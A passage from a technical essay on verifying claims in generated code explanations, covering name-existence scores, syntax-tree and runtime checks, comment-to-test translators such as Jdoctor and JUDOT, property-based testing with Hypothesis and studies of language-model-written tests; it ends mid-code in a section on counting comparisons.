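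Yang, Simoulin and colleagues (2025), in *DocAgent*, turned such lookups into a score for whole documents. DocAgent is a system in which several language-model agents document a Python repository, starting with the functions that other functions depend on. To score a document, a model first lists the classes, functions, methods and attributes that it mentions, leaving out Python's built-in types and outside libraries. A program then looks up each name in a map of the repository. The existence ratio is the share of names that it finds:

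existence ratio = names found in the repository ÷ names mentioned in the document

DocAgent's ratio was 95.7% with GPT-4o mini as the writer, against 61.1% when the same model received only the code snippet in a chat. With the older CodeLlama, the ratios were 88.2% and 68.0%. The exact values are doubtful because they don't match the counts published beside them. For the GPT-4o mini chat, the published count of verified names is larger than the count of extracted names.

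The ratio measures only whether the names exist. The `top_k` explanation would score perfectly because every name in it is real, and "a heap" isn't counted because it isn't a name from the code. A document could also score perfectly while misdescribing what a real function does, or claiming that one function calls another when it doesn't. A lookup can settle a claim about calls if it searches for the call itself. Searching for a call is also the simplest way to test for a mechanism.

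### Mechanisms

Claim 6, that `top_k` keeps a heap of k items, concerns how the function works inside. Python can parse a function into a syntax tree, a structured version of the code in which each call, condition and loop is a separate node. The check collects the name of every function that `top_k` calls and looks for heap operations:

```python
import ast, inspect

tree = ast.parse(inspect.getsource(top_k))
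calls = {ast.unparse(node.func) for node in ast.walk(tree)
         if isinstance(node, ast.Call)}
assert any("heap" in name for name in calls)
```

The only call in `top_k` is to `sorted`, so the assertion fails and the claim is false. The tree doesn't contain comments, so a comment that mentions heaps can't make the check pass, as it could with a text search.

The search can still be wrong in both directions. It would miss a heap that the programmer wrote by hand, or one inside a helper function with an unrelated name. It would also accept a heap operation in a branch of the code that never runs. A record of an actual run avoids some of these mistakes:

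```python
import sys

called = set()

def record(frame, event, arg):
    if event == "c_call":
        called.add(arg.__name__)

sys.setprofile(record)
top_k([4, 9, 1, 7], 2)
sys.setprofile(None)
assert any("heap" in name for name in called)
```

This version records the built-in functions that Python runs during the call, including those inside helpers. It also finds `sorted` and no heap operation. But a record covers only the inputs that the translator tried. For example, Python's `heapq.nlargest` normally uses a heap, but switches to `max` when asked for one item and to `sorted` when asked for at least as many items as the list holds. A check that used one of those inputs would reject a true claim.

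If `top_k` did use a heap, finding the heap would confirm only part of claim 6. The check would also have to record the heap's size during the run, since the claim specifies k items.

### What the translator should see

To write a test that runs, the translator needs to know how to call the function but not what the function does. Kang and colleagues gave their translator, a GPT-3.5 model, the comment, the method's signature, the name of its class, the constructors (the code that creates objects of that class) and some existing tests as examples. They withheld the method's body because the model might otherwise base its tests on the code instead of the comment.

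Each piece of extra information increased the share of comments for which the model wrote at least one test that ran. Without the constructors, for example, the model often couldn't create the object that the method belongs to. The model tended to copy the numbers and strings in tests from an automatic generator, EvoSuite. Once Kang and colleagues replaced these with dummy values, the tests worked about as well as examples from developers.

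The model first rewrote the comment as properties of the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]", then wrote three tests for each property. Without the first step, it often wrote tests unrelated to the comment.

According to one comment, a method for looking up table entries returns null if it doesn't recognise the column. The model wrote a test that asked for a column called "UnknownCol" and expected null. The method raised an `UnknownKeyException`, so the test failed and showed which part of the comment was false. If the model had seen the exception in the code, it might have written a test that expected it.

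The same could happen with the false claim that `top_k` raises `ValueError` if `k` is zero. A translator that can see the line `if k < 0` may assume that the explainer meant "negative", test `k = -1`, and pass the claim. A translator that sees only `top_k(xs, k)` has no reason to test any value other than zero.

Parameter names such as `xs` and `k` don't show which types the function accepts, so hiding the body will make some checks crash or use unsuitable inputs, and some true claims will get no usable verdict. Hiding it is usually still the better choice, because a crash is visible and the translator can try again with the error message, while a check that repeats what the code does looks like any other pass. Example tests contain real outputs that a check could also repeat, though this risk is milder. It helps to choose examples that call the function without exercising the behaviour in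 the claim.

Mechanism checks can follow this rule. The heap search reads the source code when it runs, but the translator can write the search from the claim alone.

### Translating by rule

Before language models could write tests, tools that translated claims into checks followed fixed rules. *iComment* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2007) extracted rules from comments in large programs, such as which lock a caller must hold, and compared them with the source code without running it. In Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache, it extracted 1,832 rules and found 60 mismatches, of which 33 were bugs in the code and 27 were bad comments.

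@tComment ran tests instead, but only for comments about null. It mainly assumed that a method should raise an error for null if the comment had a word such as "not" within three words of "null". This was right for "must not be null" but wrong for "if non-null, used to permit documents to be collected", which allows null. *Automatic generation of oracles for exceptional behaviors* (Goffi, Gorla and colleagues, 2016) introduced Toradocu, which covered every kind of error. With Toradocu, two automatic test generators found 8% and 16% more faults.

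Jdoctor extended Toradocu to returned values and preconditions. Blasi, Goffi and colleagues (2018), in *Translating Code Comments to Procedure Specifications*, designed it for Javadoc, the standard format for Java comments. Javadoc marks descriptions of parameters with `@param`, errors with `@throws` and results with `@return`. Jdoctor translates them in four steps:

1. It turns fragments into full sentences. For a parameter called `num`, "a positive number" becomes "num is a positive number".
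2. A grammar parser divides each sentence into pairs of a subject and a predicate, such as "the comparator" and "is null".
3. It matches each subject to a parameter, field or class with a nearly identical name. For the predicate, it first tries fixed patterns ("is positive" becomes `> 0`), then methods with similar names, and finally methods whose names have a similar meaning.
4. It joins the pieces into a condition in Java, keeping each "and" and "or" from the sentence.

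| Tag | Comment | Condition | What must then hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| `@param` | "must be positive and less than 1.0" | None | `fpp > 0 && fpp < 1.0` |
| `@throws` | "if vertex is not found in the graph" | `this.contains(vertex) == false` | The method raises `NullPointerException` |
| `@return` | "true if this graph did not already contain the specified edge" | `!this.containsEdge(sourceVertex, targetVertex)` | `result == true` |

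Blasi and colleagues translated 829 comments from six Java projects by hand and compared Jdoctor's output with their translations. Of the conditions that Jdoctor produced, 92% were correct (its precision), and it correctly translated 83% of the comments that had a translation (its recall). For `@return` comments, precision was 71% and recall was 69%. Jdoctor couldn't translate "the sorted array", because testing the order requires a loop, and it did poorly on comparisons between two things, such as "if xval and yval have different sizes". It probably could have translated the claim about negative `k`, but not the claim about descending order or the one comparing `k` with the length of `xs`.

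Some comments can be read in more than one way, and each reading needs a different check. "Must not be null" may mean that callers are forbidden to pass null and that the method may do anything if they do. It may also mean that the method promises to raise an error if it receives null. Only the second reading allows a test that passes null and expects an error.

Jdoctor also left out conditions, the same mistake that makes "returns every item" false for `top_k`. For example, one method raises an error if a check fails and either of two arguments is null. Jdoctor left out the part about the check failing, so a test counted as a failure whenever either argument was null and the method raised no error.

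Translating documentation literally can expose mistakes in it. The documentation for a method called `matchesNoneOf` mistakenly said that it returns true if every character matches. Jdoctor translated this as written, and the resulting assertion failed. A translator that guessed the intended meaning from the method's name would have missed the mistake.

### From conditions to tests

Testing Jdoctor's conditions still requires inputs. In `top_k`, any valid call executes the final line, so a test generator that only tries to run every line could stop without trying a `k` larger than the list. In *Automated Test Generation from Program Documentation Encoded in Code Comments*, Denaro and Gugliemo (2025) present JUDOT, which instead searches for inputs that make each condition true. They call the condition the guard and the promised result the assertion.

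To find a test that proves a comment false, JUDOT minimises a distance:

distance = (d_in + d_ret) / 2

The first term is 0 when the inputs satisfy the preconditions and the guard, and the second is 0 when the result violates the assertion. Values closer to meeting these conditions get smaller distances. For example, if the parameter `limit` must be positive, 0 gets a smaller distance than -1, which guides the search toward valid inputs. JUDOT also runs a second search for a call that satisfies the assertion, and keeps that test if it finds no violation.

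In Denaro and Gugliemo's example, a method puts a gift in a drawer. According to its comment, it returns false if the drawer already contains the gift and true otherwise. JUDOT puts the gift in the drawer first and then calls the method:

```java
Something s0 = new Something();
GiftPack gp0 = new GiftPack(s0);
Drawer d0 = new Drawer();
boolean b0 = d0.add(s0);
boolean b1 = gp0.unwrapAndSave(d0, 153);
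assertFalse(b1);
```

The method always returns true, so the test fails and reveals the fault. EvoSuite, the generator that JUDOT builds on, never tested this case in 30 runs aimed at code coverage.

On 118 Java classes, Jdoctor produced 775 pairs of guard and assertion, and JUDOT reliably tested 586 of them, about 76%. EvoSuite with the same assertions missed 87 of those. JUDOT's tests reported 107 violations, but Denaro and Gugliemo inspected them and found that only 45 were real and 62 were false alarms. Most of the false alarms occurred because Jdoctor had interpreted the comment incorrectly. A few occurred because NaN is not equal to itself, so an assertion that the result equals the input fails when both are NaN.

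Translation with 92% precision can still produce this many false alarms. Most comments in well-maintained projects are true, and a true comment passes if it is translated correctly, so mistranslations make up a large share of the failures. If 8% of the 586 tested pairs were mistranslations, that would be about 47, not far from the 62 false alarms. When most of an explainer's claims are true, many of the failures may likewise come from mistranslation.

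### What language models changed

Rules work only on the phrasing and format that their writers anticipated, but explanations are free prose. *Tratto* (Molinelli, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) compares Jdoctor with GPT-4o and with its own hybrid system, which writes a condition one symbol at a time. A program lists the symbols that could legally come next, and a small language model chooses among them, so every finished condition compiles.

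Molinelli and colleagues wrote the benchmark's 389 conditions by hand for 274 Java methods. They also reworded the comments behind 55 conditions that all three systems had got right, each in four ways, with synonyms, a different word order, typing mistakes or vaguer language.

| | Jdoctor | GPT-4o | Tratto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated conditions that were correct | 62% | 24% | 72% |
| Benchmark conditions found | 16% | 89% | 52% |
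| Correct after rewording | 22% | 95% | 89% |

Jdoctor scored much lower on this benchmark than in its own evaluation, probably in part because the benchmark included conditions from ordinary sentences and from the code, which Jdoctor doesn't read. After the 55 comments were reworded in vaguer language, Jdoctor translated none of them correctly, and GPT-4o translated 49 correctly.

GPT-4o could handle almost any comment, but it wrote 701 wrong conditions and only 217 correct ones. Many of the wrong ones were for methods where no such condition applied. For one method that prints table headers, it added a rule that the input must not be null, although nothing in the documentation or the code required this. The wrong conditions also include incomplete ones, such as "the result is not null" for a method that returns a positive number. An incomplete check is a problem here because it would pass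 a false claim that the method returns a negative number.

GPT-4o wrote 552 conditions that did not compile. It dates from 2024, and newer models probably make this mistake much less often. The test also required every condition that applied to a method, and a translator that receives one claim at a time has less opportunity to invent extra conditions.

A rule-based translator makes predictable errors. If @tComment mistranslates "non-null", it will do so in the same way every time, so a developer who finds the mistake can correct the rule and know which earlier results to recheck. A language model may translate the same claim correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, and correcting one error doesn't ensure that it will translate similar claims correctly.

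Tratto's approach suggests a compromise for checking explanations. A developer can write a fixed template for each row of the table of checks and let the model fill in only the parts that depend on the claim. For an error claim, the model fills in the call and the expected error, and the template always compares the error's type. The model can still fill in the wrong input, and a claim that fits no template needs a check written from scratch.

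## Testing claims that are meant to hold for every input

Claims 1 to 5 about `top_k` apply to every valid input, so an assertion about one list tests only a small part of each. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, express the target of a property-based test as a formula:

for all x in X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

Here f is the function, X is the set of inputs it could receive, pre is the precondition, and P is the property, a statement about an input and its output. The arrow means "implies", so the claim applies only to inputs that satisfy the precondition. X is usually too large to try in full, so the test tries a sample. One valid input for which P is false refutes the claim, but passing on a sample doesn't prove it, because an untested input might fail.

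For claim 1, x is a list `xs` and a number `k`. The precondition is that `k` is between 0 and the length of the list, and the property is that the result contains the `k` largest items.

### Writing the test

The splitter divided "Returns the k largest items of xs in descending order" into claims 1 and 2, so the sentence needs two tests:

```python
from collections import Counter
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

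@st.composite
def list_and_k(draw):
    xs = draw(st.lists(st.integers()))
    k = draw(st.integers(0, len(xs)))
    return xs, k

@given(list_and_k())
def test_k_largest(case):
    xs, k = case
    result = top_k(list(xs), k)
    left_out = Counter(xs) - Counter(result)
    assert len(result) == k
    assert not Counter(result) - Counter(xs)
    assert all(a >= b for a in result for b in left_out)

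@given(st.lists(st.integers()), st.integers(min_value=0))
def test_descending(xs, k):
    result = top_k(list(xs), k)
    assert all(a >= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
```

The generator `list_and_k` enforces the precondition of claim 1 by drawing a list and then a value of `k` that fits the list. If it drew `k` separately from all non-negative integers, most values would be larger than the length of the list. Claim 2 covers every non-negative `k`, so its test can draw the list and `k` separately.

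The assertions are the oracle, and those in `test_k_largest` require that the result has `k` items, that they all came from `xs`, and that no item left out is larger than an item returned. `Counter` records how many copies of each value a list holds, so the test also fails if a duplicate is missing or extra. Both tests give the function a copy of the list because a separate check covers claim 3, that `xs` stays unchanged.

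### A generator that is too wide

If `test_descending` draws its lists from `st.floats()` instead of `st.integers()`, it soon fails on an input such as `[0.0, nan]` with `k = 2`. Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, including `0.0 >= nan`, so the pairwise check fails on any list of two or more items that contains NaN. This is a false fail, where a true claim fails its check.

NaN also disrupts the sorting itself. `top_k([1.0, nan, 2.0], 1)` returns `[1.0]`, although 2.0 is larger. The Hypothesis tutorial has a similar example, in which a sorting function fails on `[1.0, nan, 0]`. It describes sorting with NaN as not well defined and excludes NaN with `st.floats(allow_nan=False)`.

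The explanation of `top_k` has no claim about NaN, so excluding it from the test inputs adds a condition. This is acceptable because the condition comes from the explanation's word "largest", not from the code, and "largest" assumes that the items can be ranked. If the explanation included the claim that `top_k` works with NaN, the test would need to include NaN.

A generator can also be too narrow, letting a false claim pass because the test never tries an input that breaks it. Hypothesis' *Domain and distribution* recommends using the most general generator for which the test should pass, since limiting the size or variety of inputs can exclude the ones that reveal a bug.

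### An oracle that is too weak

Suppose the function dropped repeated values:

```python
def top_distinct(xs, k):
    return sorted(set(xs), reverse=True)[:k]
```

This function passes `test_descending` on every list of integers because its output is always in order. That result is correct for claim 2, but a translator that tested only the order would also accept claim 1, which is false here. `test_k_largest` fails on `[0, 0]` with `k = 2` because the function returns one item instead of two. Naziri and colleagues also warn against testing only the order of a sorting function's output.

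The front page of the Hypothesis documentation shows a short test for a sorting function. It checks that the result is in order and that `set(lst) == set(result)`. Sets ignore repeats, so a sorting function that dropped duplicates would pass. The test also generates floats without excluding NaN, so an ordinary sorting function can fail.

### Four kinds of oracle

Naziri and colleagues classified the main oracle in 500 property-based tests that Claude Opus 5 had written for ten programs. Nearly all used one of four kinds:

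| Oracle | What it checks | Example for `top_k` | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | One result against a stated condition or a computed answer | `len(top_k(xs, k)) == min(k, len(xs))` | 54% |
| Metamorphic | Two calls whose inputs differ in a known way | `top_k(xs[::-1], k) == top_k(xs, k)` | 21% |
| Differential | The result against another implementation | `top_k(xs, k) == heapq.nlargest(k, xs)` | 19% |
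| Algebraic | That an operation and its inverse restore the original | None, because `top_k` discards items | 4% |

A contract oracle usually follows the claim most directly. In one test of cronnext, a program that lists when a scheduled job will run, Claude wrote a 92-line model of the manual's rules and compared the program's answers with the model's. For a job meant to run every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, cronnext also listed midnight on Monday.

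A differential oracle checks an answer by computing it a second way, so it doesn't require a model of the right answer. For a PostgreSQL function that returns the *n*th value in a range of rows, the test fetched the whole range from the same server and picked out the *n*th value itself. The two answers differed for one unusual type of range. The second implementation must be independent of the first. If the translator tested `top_k` against `sorted(xs, reverse=True)[:k]`, it would be comparing the code with itself. A differential test can also cover more than one claim. For example, comparing `top_k` with `heapq.nlargest` checks both the items and their order.

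Metamorphic oracles suit cases where nobody knows the right answer in advance. For example, Naziri and colleagues describe tests that check whether software running language models gives the same response whether or not it streams the text word by word. But these oracles can be weak on their own. A version of `top_k` that always returned an empty list would satisfy the example in the table.

The usual example of an algebraic property is that decoding an encoded message returns the original message. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to an Amazon toolkit function that splits a dictionary into chunks. Joining the chunks should have restored the dictionary, but the function returned the first chunk repeatedly.

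### What a pass is worth

Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default, or fewer if it runs out of different ones. If a share p of the generated inputs breaks the claim, and the test draws n inputs independently, the chance of finding at least one break is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a claim fails on p = 1% of inputs and the test runs n = 100 random inputs, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The false claim would therefore pass more than a third of the time.

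| Share of inputs that break the claim | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The same formula gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate when every run passes. Setting (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3%, so if more than about 3% of the generator's inputs broke the claim, 100 independent runs would reveal it at least 95% of the time. For a larger number of runs, n, the bound is roughly 3/n.

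This bound applies only to the inputs the generator draws, in the proportions it draws them. Suppose an explanation falsely claimed that `top_k` never returns the same value twice. If the test used lists of two numbers drawn evenly from 1,000 values, with `k = 2`, only 0.1% of the lists would contain a repeat, and 100 runs would probably miss them. With only ten possible values, 10% of the lists would contain a repeat, and 100 runs would almost certainly find one.

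Hypothesis is designed to find failures quickly, not to imitate real use. It favours the ends of a range, copies parts of earlier inputs to create repeated values, and tries constants from the source code, so its inputs are neither independent nor evenly distributed. The 3% is therefore only a rough guide and doesn't estimate how often the claim would be wrong for someone using the function.

The default of 100 inputs suits tests that developers run repeatedly, because a later run may catch what an earlier one missed. For a one-off test, the Hypothesis settings guide describes tens of thousands of inputs as reasonable, and it mentions bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library, that appeared only after several million. A check on an explanation may run only once, and a call to `top_k` takes almost no time, so the translator could raise the limit well above 100.

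Adding a few hand-picked inputs also helps. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet write both property-based tests and ordinary example tests for 16 programming problems whose standard solutions had bugs in unusual cases. Each kind caught the bug in 11 problems, and together they caught it in 13. The sample is small, and Tanaka and colleagues had first removed defective tests.

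### Shrinking a failing input

A random failing input may be a list of 40 large numbers, which makes the mistake hard to see. When a test fails, the testing library Hypothesis searches for a simpler input that still fails, which is called shrinking. One Hypothesis example tests the claim that every integer from 0 to 200 is below 50, and the library reports 50, the smallest number that breaks the claim. Hypothesis then runs the smallest failing input again to check that the failure repeats.

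Shrinking also helps a person decide whether the claim or the test is wrong. A failure on `[0, 0]` suggests that the claim is wrong about duplicates, while a failure on `[0.0, nan]` suggests that the generator produces inputs the claim wasn't meant to cover.

### Discarded inputs

Sometimes a generator can't easily produce only valid inputs, so the test has to throw some away. In Hypothesis, a test can begin with `assume(k <= len(xs))`, which abandons any input that doesn't meet the condition and tries another. Abandoned inputs don't count towards the limit on how many inputs are checked, so a test that keeps only even numbers runs about 200 times to check 100 even ones.

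Leaving the test early has a different effect:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()), st.integers())
def test_too_few_checks(xs, k):
    if not 0 <= k <= len(xs):
        return
    assert len(top_k(xs, k)) == k
```

Each early return counts as a passing run even though no assertion ran, as the Hypothesis tutorial warns. If 90 of 100 runs return early, only ten inputs have tested the claim. A failure that affects 1% of valid inputs would then have about a 10% chance of appearing, and a pass would rule out only failure rates above about 26%. Hypothesis can warn when a test discards too many inputs through `assume()` or filters, as Hypothesis' *Health checks* explains, but it can't detect inputs skipped by an early return.

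Discarding inputs can also remove those that would refute the claim. The PostgreSQL test that Naziri and colleagues describe discards every query that the server rejects, so it cannot detect a server that rejects valid queries. In another case, Claude found and reported that a PyTorch function failed when called with no dimensions to rearrange. The final version of the test no longer generated such calls, so it would have passed without revealing the failure.

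To skip negative values of `k`, a translator might wrap the call to `top_k` in a block that ignores every `ValueError`. The test would then also ignore a `ValueError` that the function wrongly raised when `k` was zero. Generating valid inputs directly, as `list_and_k` does, avoids this problem.

### Property-based tests written by language models

Vikram, Sunshine and colleagues (2023) introduced Proptest-AI in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* The tool gives a model the documentation of one Python function and asks it for tests. They tried it on 40 functions from ten libraries with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ran each test 1,000 times. They called a test valid if it never crashed and sound if none of its assertions failed.

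The best results came from GPT-4 when it listed the properties in one step and wrote the tests in the next. Of its 733 tests, 42% were both valid and sound, compared with 25% when it did everything in one step. The causes of failure resemble those in the `top_k` examples:

- A generator for lengths of time had no upper limit on the number of days, so Python raised an `OverflowError`.
- The documentation of a NumPy function promises an output of the same shape as the input under certain conditions. The test left out the conditions.
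- A test of calendar weeks overlooked that the first days of January can belong to the last week of the previous year. The assertion held for most dates and failed for a few.

Passing tests were often too weak to detect mistakes. To measure this, Vikram and colleagues had GPT-4 list five documented properties of each function and, for each property, write altered versions of the function, called mutants, that broke it. A mutant calls the real function and then changes the result, for example by reversing it. A test that fails on a mutant can detect that kind of mistake. GPT-4's valid and sound tests detected at least one mutant for only 20.5% of the 200 properties, even with five attempts per function. For `top_k`, `test_descending` would detect a mutant that reversed the result, but not one that dropped the last item.

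Vikram and colleagues generally treated a failed assertion as a mistake in the test. That is reasonable for well-tested libraries, but when checking an explanation, it would mean blaming the test even when the claim is false.

Maaz and colleagues wrote Agentic PBT, a set of instructions for a coding agent. The agent reads the code and documentation, writes and runs tests, and revises any test whose failure it considers a false alarm. It is instructed to test only properties explicitly claimed for the code. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56.

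Two of the researchers judged a sample of 50 from the highest-scoring 80% of these reports. They thought 56% described real bugs and 32% were worth reporting to the developers. Of the 21 reports that Claude rated highest, 18 described real bugs. One showed that a NumPy function for drawing random numbers sometimes returned negative values from a distribution that has none, and NumPy's developers accepted a fix.

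The judges often disagreed at first, with a kappa of only 0.31. A failing test may reflect an unusual design choice instead of a bug. For example, the agent expected the class `LookupDict` to behave like a Python dictionary, but the class's developers never intended it to. Checking an explanation avoids some of this uncertainty because the claim states what to test, although the claim's wording can still be ambiguous.

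### Newer models and larger programs

Naziri and colleagues tested both systems on programs beyond ordinary Python libraries: deep learning frameworks (JAX and PyTorch), databases (PostgreSQL and ArangoDB), system software (OpenSSH and cronie), compilers (GCC and Clang), and software for running language models (vLLM and SGLang). Most of these take text in their own language as input, such as database queries or whole programs, so valid inputs are harder to generate.

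They chose 30 documented features of each program and had Claude Opus 5 write tests with each system. Proptest-AI produced 6,853 tests and Agentic PBT 2,352, at a similar total cost. They ran the tests for 30 minutes per program, then sampled 30 distinct failures from each system and judged them by hand. They counted a failure as real if it violated documented behaviour, exposed a security problem, or showed a difference from another implementation of the same specification.

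Of 30 sampled failures from each system, 9 from Agentic PBT and 4 from Proptest-AI were real. The 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 48% and 5% to 30%, so the samples are too small to show that one system is better. Both intervals are below 50%, which shows that most failures from each system were false alarms, even with a recent model.

Of the properties in Agentic PBT's tests, 78% were stated in documentation and another 14% in code. Language models labeled the sources, and two of them agreed only moderately (kappa was 0.49). A test of a documented property can still raise a false alarm if it misstates the property, leaves out a condition or generates invalid inputs.

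In a separate search for bugs, Naziri and colleagues used Agentic PBT on 742 features. A language model discarded likely false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced each remaining failure before reporting it. Of the 180 bugs they reported, developers have confirmed 109 (65 new and 44 that others had also reported), rejected 3, and not yet responded to 68. Wrong results, rather than crashes or hangs, made up 156 of the reported bugs, so only a test with a suitable oracle could find them. The low rejection rate is due to the review as much as to the tests. An automatic reward would normally be computed from the failures without that review, so false alarms would lower the scores of true claims.

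### Tests of known bugs

Checking a sample of failures shows how many are real, but not how many bugs the tests missed. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 365 bugs inserted into 40 Python libraries and divided into 100 problems. Random inputs rarely trigger these bugs unless the generator targets the right cases. An agent reads the documentation and writes Hypothesis tests. It gets credit for a bug if a test fails with the bug present and passes without it, so a test that always fails gets no credit.

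Across nine models, the share of bugs found ranged from 42.1% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 83.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%. When told only to write a test that fails, with no mention of property-based testing, Opus 4.8 found 39.3%, because it usually stopped after the first bug. Telling it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation accounted for almost all of the improvement.

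Jing and colleagues also examined a sample of the property-based tests that missed bugs. In 31% of cases, the agent had used `assume()` to discard the inputs that trigger the bug. In another 31%, the generator's range didn't include those inputs. Over half of the sampled misses therefore came from the choice of inputs, which a developer who checks only the assertions would overlook.

Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, changed the order in which the agent reads its sources. The agent first writes properties using only the program's specification, then reads the code to find inputs that might break them. It can add properties after opening the code, but it must not treat the code as the authority on what is correct.

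They compared this method with a version of Agentic PBT that was given only the code. Both used Claude Opus 5 and were tested on 25 applications that coding agents had built from written requirements.

| | Specification first | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Likely bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Found by this method alone | 56 | 43 |

Only 70 of the 169 distinct bugs appeared in both sets. Bugs that only the specification-first method found often broke rules about how the product should work. For example, a request to follow a public account stayed pending. Bugs that only the code-based method found more often involved malformed input, such as an empty quantity in a shopping cart. On PBT-Bench, where both methods could read the documentation, the results were much closer, with 88% and 85% of the bugs found.

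The two methods also used different prompts, so reading order may not explain the whole difference. In a more closely matched comparison, testing properties based only on the specification found fewer bugs than testing properties based only on the code, although the bugs were again different.

The share of failures that turn out to be real varies greatly between these studies:

| Study and method | Programs | Failures judged | Judge | Real |
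|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maaz and colleagues, Agentic PBT | Popular Python packages | 50 selected reports | Researchers | 56% |
| Naziri and colleagues, Agentic PBT | Ten widely used programs | 30 distinct failures | Researchers | 30% |
| Naziri and colleagues, Proptest-AI | The same ten programs | 30 distinct failures | Researchers | 13% |
| Shukla and colleagues, specification first | 25 new applications | 204 failing tests | Claude Opus 5 | 95% |
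| Shukla and colleagues, code only | The same 25 applications | 193 failing tests | Claude Opus 5 | 96% |

Part of the gap probably comes from the judges, since Shukla and colleagues used the same model to write the tests and to review them. They checked 25 of the likely bugs by hand and agreed with the model on all of them. The programs also matter, because new applications written by agents contain many bugs, so a failing test is likely to have found one. In mature programs, and for the mostly true comments that JUDOT tested, more of the failures come from mistakes in the tests.

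One bug from the study by Shukla and colleagues shows why the property should come before the code. In a chat application, the requirements allow a member with the right permission to remove someone of equal rank. The server followed this rule, but the user interface didn't offer the option. The code-based test checked only whether the server and interface agreed. It correctly failed, but the agent then proposed changing the server, which was already correct. The specification-first test compared the server with the requirements and showed that the mistake was in the interface.

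A translator can work in the same order, with the claim in place of the specification. It would write the precondition and the property for claim 1 without seeing the body of `top_k`, and these would stay fixed. It could then read the code, find the condition `k < 0`, and make the generator try `k = 0` often. At this stage it should be able to add valid inputs but not remove any, because a removed input may be the one that refutes the claim.

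## Checking claims about running time and memory

One input can refute a claim about the values a function returns. No single run can refute claim 7, that `top_k` runs in O(n log k) time, because big-O notation describes what happens as inputs grow without limit. Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025), in *BigO(Bench)*, give the usual definition. If T(n) is the cost of running a program on inputs of size n, then T(n) is O(h(n)) when there are constants c > 0 and n₀ such that:

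T(n) ≤ c · h(n) for every n ≥ n₀

Any finite set of measurements is compatible with this, because c may be very large or n₀ may lie beyond the largest size tested. T(n) also usually means the worst case, the most time or memory used on any input of size n. A test covers only some of those inputs, so the highest value it finds is a lower bound on the worst case.

Big-O literally gives only an upper limit, so a claim that `top_k` runs in O(n!) time would be true. Chambon and colleagues note that programmers normally mean the tightest limit that holds. The translator should read explanations the same way.

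Measurements can still show how running time or memory use grew on particular inputs over a particular range, and which of several curves best fits that growth. *How many interchanges does the selection sort make for iid geometric(p) input?* (2012) calls a limit fitted this way "empirical O". It argues that programmers may reasonably prefer this to the theoretical limit when choosing an algorithm, since they only run code on finite inputs.

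### Measuring growth

1. Choose a family of inputs, such as shuffled lists of n different numbers, with k = 10.
2. Increase n by a constant factor each time, over as wide a range as the time budget allows.
3. Time each run or count a basic operation, such as comparisons between items. Repeat each timing and keep the shortest, because other programs on the computer can slow a run down but rarely speed it up.
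4. Fit a curve for each candidate, such as a · n and a · n log n, choosing the constant a that gives the smallest error.
5. Compare the errors. If a faster-growing curve fits clearly better than the claimed one, the measurements count against the claim.

The last step needs a numerical comparison because a graph can be misleading. *CASET* (2024), which estimates complexity from records of a program's execution, fitted an n log n curve and a quadratic curve to data from merge sort. The two looked almost the same when plotted, but their errors differed by a factor of ten.

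### Why timing struggles with `top_k`

`top_k` actually runs in O(n log n) time. Suppose a check keeps k at 10 and increases n from 10,000 to 1 million:

| | Work at n = 10,000 | Work at n = 1 million | Growth | Log-log slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed: n log₂ k | 33,000 | 3.3 million | 100-fold | 1.00 |
| True: n log₂ n | 133,000 | 19.9 million | 150-fold | 1.09 |

The slope is the steepness of the line when both axes are logarithmic:

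slope = log(growth in work) / log(growth in n)

The true running time gives a slope of log 150 / log 100, or about 1.09. A wider range of n doesn't make this slope easier to distinguish from the claimed one. If n grew to 100 million, the true work would grow 20,000-fold instead of the claimed 10,000-fold, but the slope would fall to about 1.08. Comparing the fitted curves directly works better.

Timing errors can hide the difference between 100-fold and 150-fold growth. If start-up costs make the first run 50% too slow, `top_k`'s running time appears to grow 100-fold and the false claim passes. A true claim can also fail when small lists fit in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, but large ones don't. If each item then takes 50% longer to process at the larger size, a linear function's running time grows 150-fold. A program can store results and return them on repeated calls, so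 repeats need fresh inputs or a fresh process.

Constant factors can also make timing tests misleading. A function that takes 100n steps is slower than one that takes n log₂ n steps until n exceeds 2¹⁰⁰, so speed at one input size is little evidence of how running time grows.

*An empirical estimation for time and memory algorithm complexities* (Agenis-Nevers, Bokde and colleagues, 2019) tested a curve-fitting tool for R on algorithms with known running times. The tool identified the quadratic time of bubble sort in 97% of runs, but the logarithmic time of a tree-splitting algorithm in only 38%. It also sometimes mistook n log n growth for linear growth. Finding the largest item in a list takes linear time, but this became clear only with more than 100 million items. The tool warns that a result of "constant" may only mean the runs were too short.

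### Counting comparisons instead

Claim 7 differs from the truth mainly in the role of k, so a better check holds n fixed and varies k. It also counts comparisons, which are the same on a fast computer and a slow one:

```python
import random

class Counted:
    calls = 0
    def __init__(self, value):
        self.value = value
    def __lt__(self, other):
        Counted.calls += 1
        return self.value < other.value

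def comparisons(n, k):
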